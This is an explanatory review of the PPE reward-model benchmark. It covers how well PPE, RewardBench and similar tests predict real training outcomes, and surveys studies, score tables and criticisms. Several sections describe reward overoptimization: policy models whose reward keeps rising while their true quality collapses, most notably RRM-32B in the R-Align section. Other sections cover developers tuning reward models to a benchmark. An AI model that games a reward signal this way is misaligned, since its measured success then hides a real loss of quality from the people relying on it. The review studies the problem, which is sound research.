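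So the -0.81 for RewardBench resembles the -0.86 in PPE's vote experiment but probably has a different cause. There is no sign of a lineage effect in PPE's votes. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B shares a base model with the Llama model that Frick and colleagues trained, yet training with it produced a model no better than the original. InternLM2-7B-Reward, from an unrelated family, produced the third-best model. The training method may explain why lineage didn't matter, since PPO scores responses repeatedly and PPE's experiment ranked them only once, which gave a mismatch fewer chances to do damage.

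The correlation between the benchmarks also depends on which reward models are in the sample. Malik and colleagues report that, over the 17 reward models, RewardBench correlates at 0.94 with PPE's human preference accuracy and at 0.97 with its correctness accuracy. Without the three bad reward models, the correlations fall to 0.26 and 0.65. Among the seven reward models in PPE's vote experiment with a known RewardBench score, the correlation with human preference accuracy is -0.51. RewardBench and PPE both give the bad reward models low scores, but they rank the best ones differently. PPE's negative finding about RewardBench concerned the best ones, so the high correlations over all 17 don't contradict it.

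Tuning reward models for RewardBench may have widened the disagreement. Malik and colleagues found that scores on RewardBench and RewardBench 2 agree less closely for other developers' reward models than for the ones they trained themselves. They take this as a possible sign that developers had been optimizing for RewardBench. PPE's vote experiment used other developers' popular reward models, where such tuning would matter most.

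RewardBench may not have been the only benchmark that failed to predict PPE's human votes. Five of PPE's nine reward models appear in RM-Bench's published top 20, and their average accuracy there has a correlation of -0.61 with their Arena scores. RMB also ranked five of the nine, and its correlation is 0.42. Samples of five are very weak evidence, but they give no reason to think that Arena's voters rewarded resistance to style tricks, which is RM-Bench's specialty.

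### Why similar accuracy can lead to different results

In all of these experiments the true quality of a response is uncertain, so a weak correlation could be the fault of the outcome test. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, removed this problem by simulating the human. They trained ten reward models on the same data with different shares of the labels flipped. Each took a turn as the truth, with the other nine as imperfect copies, which gave 90 combinations. For each one, Wen and colleagues measured the copy's accuracy on RewardBench's prompts and responses, optimized Llama-3-8B-Instruct with the copy, and calculated how much of the possible improvement it had achieved:

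$$\frac{J_{\text{copy}}-J_{\text{start}}}{J_{\text{truth}}-J_{\text{start}}}$$

J is the average true score of the starting model, the model optimized with the copy, or the model optimized with the true scores. A value of 1 means that the copy's errors did not reduce the gain from training, and a negative value means that training with the copy made the model worse.

Accuracy correlated with this measure at 0.75 for best-of-N sampling and 0.64 for PPO. Despite these correlations, copies with similar accuracy often produced quite different results. For PPO, picking the most accurate copy worked about as well as always getting the second-best of nine policy models.

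A simple model shows what accuracy would have to capture. Suppose that a reward model's score is the true score plus independent random noise, and that both follow a normal distribution with variances σ_r² and σ_z². If training raises the reward score by one point, the true score rises on average by

$$d = \frac{\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_r^2+\sigma_z^2}$$

Wen and colleagues relate d to accuracy through an integral that they solve numerically, but it also has an exact solution:

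$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin\sqrt{d}}{\pi}$$

At 60% accuracy, about 10% of a gain in reward score is real. The real share rises to half at 75% accuracy and about 90% at 90% accuracy. If reward models worked like this, a developer would need to know only their accuracy.

The best-of-N results did not follow this curve closely. Harder optimization hardly ever lowered the true score when one reward model served as the truth, but with another it lowered the score for nearly every copy, including copies about as accurate as those in the first case. This is probably because real errors are not independent noise. Accuracy averages over errors on a fixed set of responses, while optimization selects for the responses that the reward model overrates most.

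Wen and colleagues tested several ideas for better benchmarks, and the results only partly support PPE's design. Using more responses per prompt improved the predictions, which supports PPE's use of 32 responses rather than RewardBench's two. The benefit for PPO largely disappeared when they held the number of human comparisons fixed, but PPE's correctness labels come from programs, so this limit hardly applies to them. Taking the test responses from the model to be trained did not consistently help. For PPO it gave a rank correlation of 0.65, against 0.61 with RewardBench's original responses, but for best-of-N sampling it gave 0.64 against 0.75. This weakens Frick and colleagues' objection that curated pairs differ from what a reward model sees in training.

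Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of the gaps between scores. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that these gaps can matter a great deal for PPO and similar methods. Suppose a policy model is equally likely to give a good, a middling or a bad response. One reward model scores them 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49, which is perfectly accurate. Another scores them 1, 0 and 0.5, so it gets one pair in three wrong by putting the bad response above the middling one. Training with the second reward model still moves the policy model much more strongly towards the good response, because the first one's scores are too close together to change the policy model much.

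Razin and colleagues measure the spread by the variance V of the reward scores over the policy model's own responses. They show that the time needed to raise the true score by a given amount grows at least in proportion to

$$V^{-1/3}$$

In the example, the second reward model's variance is 2,500 times as large, which makes this lower limit on training time about 14 times shorter. Developers usually rescale reward scores, which removes differences in overall scale. Rescaling does not help if a reward model separates other models' responses widely but separates those of the policy model being trained only narrowly. Razin and colleagues prove that different policy models can need different reward models, which may explain why Malik and colleagues' mismatched reward models failed. Some of the proofs assume a much simplified policy model, but experiments with language models of up to 8 billion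 parameters agreed with them. In some cases, training on a reward model with widely spread scores even worked better than training on the true score.

Accuracy had an easier task in PPE's vote experiment, because DPO ignores the gaps between scores too.

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) asked which benchmark designs best predict over-optimization. They recommend that the chosen and rejected responses differ in little besides correctness, that each test involve many comparisons across a wide range of responses, and that the responses come from a variety of models. PPE's correctness data follows the first two recommendations well but the third less well, since its responses come from only four models. However, Kim and colleagues found that designs with an extremely high correlation with over-optimization predicted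 some kinds of downstream performance less well. They therefore advise using over-optimization as a tool for designing benchmarks, not as the goal.

### A 2026 test with reward models that explain themselves

Many newer reward models are generative, meaning they write out a comparison of two responses before naming the better one. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) compared two of these, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, which scored 65.2% and 65.1% on PPE's human preference data and were within a point of each other on RewardBench 2. It then used each to train Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning. The policy model trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse even as its reward kept rising.

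The two reward models differed in their reasoning. Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro write a reference explanation for each human vote and check whether the reward model's explanation matched it. When RRM-32B picked the right response on PPE, its reasoning failed this check 62% of the time, against 37% for Qwen3-14B. A typical failure is choosing a sympathetic reply for its bullet points rather than its sympathy. Across the reward models that Lai and colleagues used to train policy models, the correlation between benchmark accuracy and the policy models' results was only 0.22 for PPE and 0.38 for RewardBench 2. When a correct choice counted only if the reasoning also passed the check, the correlations rose to 0.96 and 0.92.

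Gemini 3 Pro's judgments are questionable, since it had to guess why a stranger voted as they did, and its own explanations passed its own check more than 98% of the time. The sample is also tiny, and RRM-32B strongly influences the result. Across the six other reward models whose results Lai and colleagues list, the correlation with the outcome is 0.65 for PPE accuracy and 0.92 for the stricter measure. PPE was a fair guide to those six, but RRM-32B's PPE score gave no indication that it would ruin its policy model.

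## Evidence from use: who adopted PPE, and what users criticised

Alibaba's Qwen team reported PPE scores before the end of 2024, and DeepSeek, Meta and Skywork AI followed in 2025. Most developers use PPE as another accuracy test alongside RewardBench.

Accuracy is convenient partly because it can also be measured for AI judges, which can compare two responses but not easily 32. Frick and colleagues therefore drew five pairs of one correct and one incorrect response from each prompt in the correctness data, for a total of nearly 12,800 comparisons.

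### Scores since 2024

*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang et al., 2025) tested DeepSeek-GRM-27B, which writes its own grading principles and a critique before scoring each response from 1 to 10. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang et al., 2025) trained Meta's judge to reason before naming the better response. RRM-32B, from *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025), works similarly. That paper uses only three of PPE's five correctness tests: MMLU-Pro, MATH and GPQA. The Skywork models are ordinary reward models that Liu, Zeng and colleagues trained on 26 million preference pairs. DRM-Multi-8B, from *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He et al., 2026), produces a spread of possible scores for each response instead of a single number.

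| Reward model | PPE human preference | PPE correctness | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B (2024) | 66.6 | 69 | – |
| DeepSeek-GRM-27B (2025) | 64.7 | 59.8 | 86.0 |
| DeepSeek-GRM-27B, 32 samples with filtering | 67.2 | 63.2 | 90.4 |
| DeepSeek-BTRM-27B (2025) | 68.3 | 66.7 | 81.7 |
| J1-Llama-70B (2025) | 66.3 | 72.9 | 93.3 |
| RRM-32B (2025) | – | 80.7 (three tests) | 91.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B (2025) | 77.3 | 83.4 | 96.4 |
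| The same, experimental 40M version | 79.8 | 87.2 | 97.8 |
| DRM-Multi-8B (2026) | 62.5 | 63.8 | – |

Athene-RM-70B, the best reward model in the PPE paper, averages about 72% on the three tests used to evaluate RRM-32B. Skywork's smallest Llama model, with 1 billion parameters, matches Athene's 66.6% on the human votes.

Which of the two DeepSeek models ranks higher depends on the benchmark. Liu, Wang and colleagues built DeepSeek-BTRM-27B, a conventional reward model, from the same base model as DeepSeek-GRM-27B and trained it on all the data it could use. It scores higher than the GRM on both parts of PPE but lower on RewardBench and RMB. They attribute such uneven results to bias towards particular domains, and they prefer the GRM, which has the higher average over the four scores (69.9 against 68.6). Without RewardBench, the GRM's lead would shrink to 64.5 against 64.3. A developer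 who relied on PPE's vote experiment would choose DeepSeek-BTRM-27B instead.

### What developers use PPE for

Whitehouse and colleagues report their PPE results first but chose their final models by accuracy on RewardBench. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) gives detailed results for PPE's correctness data alongside RewardBench and RMB. *CSPF* (2026) uses PPE's human votes to test whether a method for combining reward models works outside the data it was adapted to. But both datasets consist of Chatbot Arena votes, so the test is easier than the label "out-of-distribution" suggests.

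A few papers go beyond pairwise comparisons. Liu, Zeng and colleagues plot best-of-N curves on PPE's correctness data, and nearly all of their models keep improving as N grows. Wang, He and colleagues do the same and find that some older reward models level off or get worse at large N.

Wang, He and colleagues also trained policy models, starting from Tulu 3 8B SFT and using three reward models. This is a useful check on PPE, though AI judges rated the results instead of voters. On MT-Bench, the policy model trained with ArmoRM scored 71.5, the one trained with FsfairX 73.6 and the one trained with DRM-Multi 74.8. ArmoRM had scored well above FsfairX on both RewardBench (90.4 against 84.7) and RewardBench 2 (66.5 against 62.9). On PPE's human votes, FsfairX scored higher than ArmoRM (63.1 against 60.6), as on MT-Bench, but it also scored slightly higher than DRM-Multi. Three policy models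 are too few to prove much, but the result is consistent with the vote experiment.

PPE scores also vary from paper to paper. Frick and colleagues measured 56.6% on the human votes for Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, while Liu, Zeng and colleagues, who built that model, measured 60.3%. The model and dataset were the same, so the difference must come from how each team ran the test. Using the higher figure lowers the correlation between PPE accuracy and the Arena scores in Frick's experiment only from 0.71 to 0.67. Scores for AI judges vary even more. In Frick and colleagues' tests, Claude 3.5 scored 68% on correctness with one judging prompt and 59% with another. A one- or two-point lead between scores from different papers is therefore not evidence that one model is better.

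*Reward Auditor* (2025) argues that testing reward models by their accuracy on a given set of samples hides weaknesses that appear in real use, and names PPE as one example.

### RewardBench's saturation and formatting cues

Within a year, the best RewardBench score had passed 95%, leaving little room to measure further improvement. In *Reward Model Evaluation in June 2025*, Zhilin Wang guesses that only about 95% of the benchmark's labels are correct. If so, Skywork's experimental reward model, which scores 97.8%, must agree with more than half of the wrong labels.

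Some of the cues are easy to see. In the mathematics pairs, one solution puts its final answer in a LaTeX box and the other puts it after a row of hash signs and the word "Answer". GPT-4 labelled many of the hard chat pairs, and Wang reports that reward models trained on GPT-4's judgements performed differently on those pairs than on the ones labelled by people. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) also describes RewardBench as nearly saturated and says it favours such models, but uses it because it remains popular.

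Liu, Zeng and colleagues found that 16 of the top 20 models on the RewardBench leaderboard shared a base model or had very similar training data. One of these models, QRM-Gemma-2-27B, scores 94.4 on RewardBench but only 52.3% on PPE's human votes, where guessing would score about 50%.

That is an extreme case, but the general pattern is not much better. Liu, Zeng and colleagues list scores for 24 conventional reward models besides their new series. Calculated from those scores, the correlation between RewardBench and PPE is 0.49 for PPE's correctness accuracy and -0.03 for its human preference accuracy. Leaving out QRM-Gemma-2-27B raises the second figure only to 0.17. A reward model's RewardBench score therefore barely helps predict how often it agrees with Chatbot Arena's voters.

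### Overfitting, and tasks a program can check

Wang has two main objections to PPE. The first is that developers could overfit to the correctness data by training on checked answers to the same five tests. The second is that a program can check those answers, so it could also supply the reward during training without a reward model.

Wang also wrongly calls PPE "English-Only". Of its 16,038 human votes, 7,196 are on prompts in other languages, most commonly Chinese (1,823) and Russian (1,779). The review lists only the five correctness tests as PPE's domains, so Wang seems to have overlooked the votes, although the review's figure for PPE's size includes them.

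J1's results partly test the first objection. Its 22,000 training pairs include 5,000 built from MATH prompts, with wrong answers that a language model actually produced. If training on these pairs mostly taught J1 to pass one test, its gains should be concentrated in MATH. The table shows how many points each J1 model gained over the Llama model it started from.

| PPE test | J1-Llama-8B | J1-Llama-70B |
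|---|---|---|
| MATH | 7.1 | 12.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | 9.3 | 6.9 |
| MBPP-Plus | 3.0 | 6.4 |
| IFEval | 1.2 | 5.0 |
| GPQA | 1.8 | 4.7 |
| Human preference | 3.9 | 0.4 |

The larger model gained most on MATH, as Wang would predict, but it also improved by about five points or more on four tests that its training data did not draw on. The smaller model gained most on MMLU-Pro. *Reward Reasoning Model* provides similar evidence. Its 7-billion-parameter version had none of the program-checked pairs in its training mixture and still reached 88.0% on MATH, compared with 79% for Athene-RM-70B.

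A better explanation is that these models work out the answer themselves and then choose the response that matches it. DeepSeek-R1, a general reasoning model with no special training as a judge, scores 76.5% on PPE's correctness data in Whitehouse and colleagues' tests. This ability is useful for best-of-N sampling, but it hardly helps with the human votes, where DeepSeek-R1 scores 68.0% and J1-Llama-70B 66.3%. Reasoning has mostly raised scores on correctness, the part of PPE that predicted the public's votes less well. RRM-32B, which reached 80.7% on the three correctness tests, is also the reward model that ruined its policy model in Lai and colleagues' experiment.

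The second objection is weaker than it looks, because programs that check answers also make mistakes and many questions have no answer key. Wang mentions that these programs can reject "180 minutes" when the answer key has "3 hours", and that reward models can complement them. *Reward Reasoning Model* used its reward model to train a language model on questions without reference answers, and the language model improved on GPQA. A developer doing this needs to know whether a reward model recognises correct answers, and tests with known answers are the obvious way to find out.

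Malik and colleagues' objection to prompt reuse is harder to dismiss when a developer will judge the finished policy model on MATH or IFEval, because a reward model chosen for its score on prompts from those benchmarks already has an advantage there.

### One vote per pair

Malik and colleagues' other objection, that preferences are subjective, applies to PPE's votes. Wang, He and colleagues examined MultiPref, a dataset in which several people judge the same pair, and found opposing preferences in 46% of cases. PPE has only one vote per pair, so it cannot show whether people would nearly all agree or split evenly.

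Frick and colleagues rely on the number of votes to deal with noise, which works when the noise is random. If a quarter of the votes were flipped at random, a four-point gap between two reward models would shrink to about two points but keep its direction, and PPE has enough votes to detect a gap of that size. More votes do not correct for tastes that most voters share, such as a preference for long answers.

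Disagreement also limits how high an honest score can go. Suppose a share m of voters prefers the more popular response in a pair. The best possible reward model picks that response and matches a random voter with probability m, while two random voters agree with probability m² + (1 − m)². If two voters agree at an average rate A over all pairs, it follows that

$$\text{accuracy} \le \frac{1+\sqrt{2A-1}}{2}$$

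Wang, He and colleagues cite an agreement rate of about 63% for Anthropic's HH preference data. At that rate, no reward model could be expected to score above 75.5%. For Skywork's scores of 77.3% and 79.8% to be possible, PPE's voters would have to agree at least 65% and 68% of the time, respectively. That is plausible because PPE leaves out ties, but the Skywork models would be close to the limit unless voters agree much more often.

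Leaked test data could also explain this result. Liu, Zeng and colleagues removed training examples that shared a run of 13 words with a benchmark prompt, but this filter cannot catch prompts shorter than 13 words, which are common in chat. They later searched both prompts and responses for shared runs as short as five words and had a language model review the matches. The review found no real contamination, so copied test items are an unlikely explanation.

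Overfitting can also occur without any test items leaking, and this is harder to rule out. Liu, Zeng and colleagues tracked their models' average score on six benchmarks, including both parts of PPE, while comparing ways of selecting training data. Choosing a method this way can favour quirks of the benchmarks. Whether or not this happened, it is unclear why their 8-billion-parameter Qwen model scores 70.6% on the votes, nearly seven points below the Llama model of the same size, which was trained on the same 26 million pairs.

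### Renewing the data

Frick and colleagues expected leakage, and proposed collecting new votes and adding other tests with checkable answers to the correctness part. Updating the benchmark would also add responses from newer models, as the current ones come from models released in 2023 and 2024. The mathematics test especially needs updating. It predicted the public's votes best of the five correctness tests, but RRM-32B had already reached 95.4% on it by May 2025, using five judgements per pair.

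The PPE scores in the table all come from the original data, including those published in September 2026. Developers have a practical reason not to change the data, because they copy one another's results. Wang, He and colleagues took most of their comparison scores from Liu, Zeng and colleagues, which they could not have done if the votes had changed in between. New votes would also lack PPE's main selling point, the correlation of 0.77, which was measured with the original votes. Testing whether new votes predict anything would require training another group of policy models and collecting votes on them.
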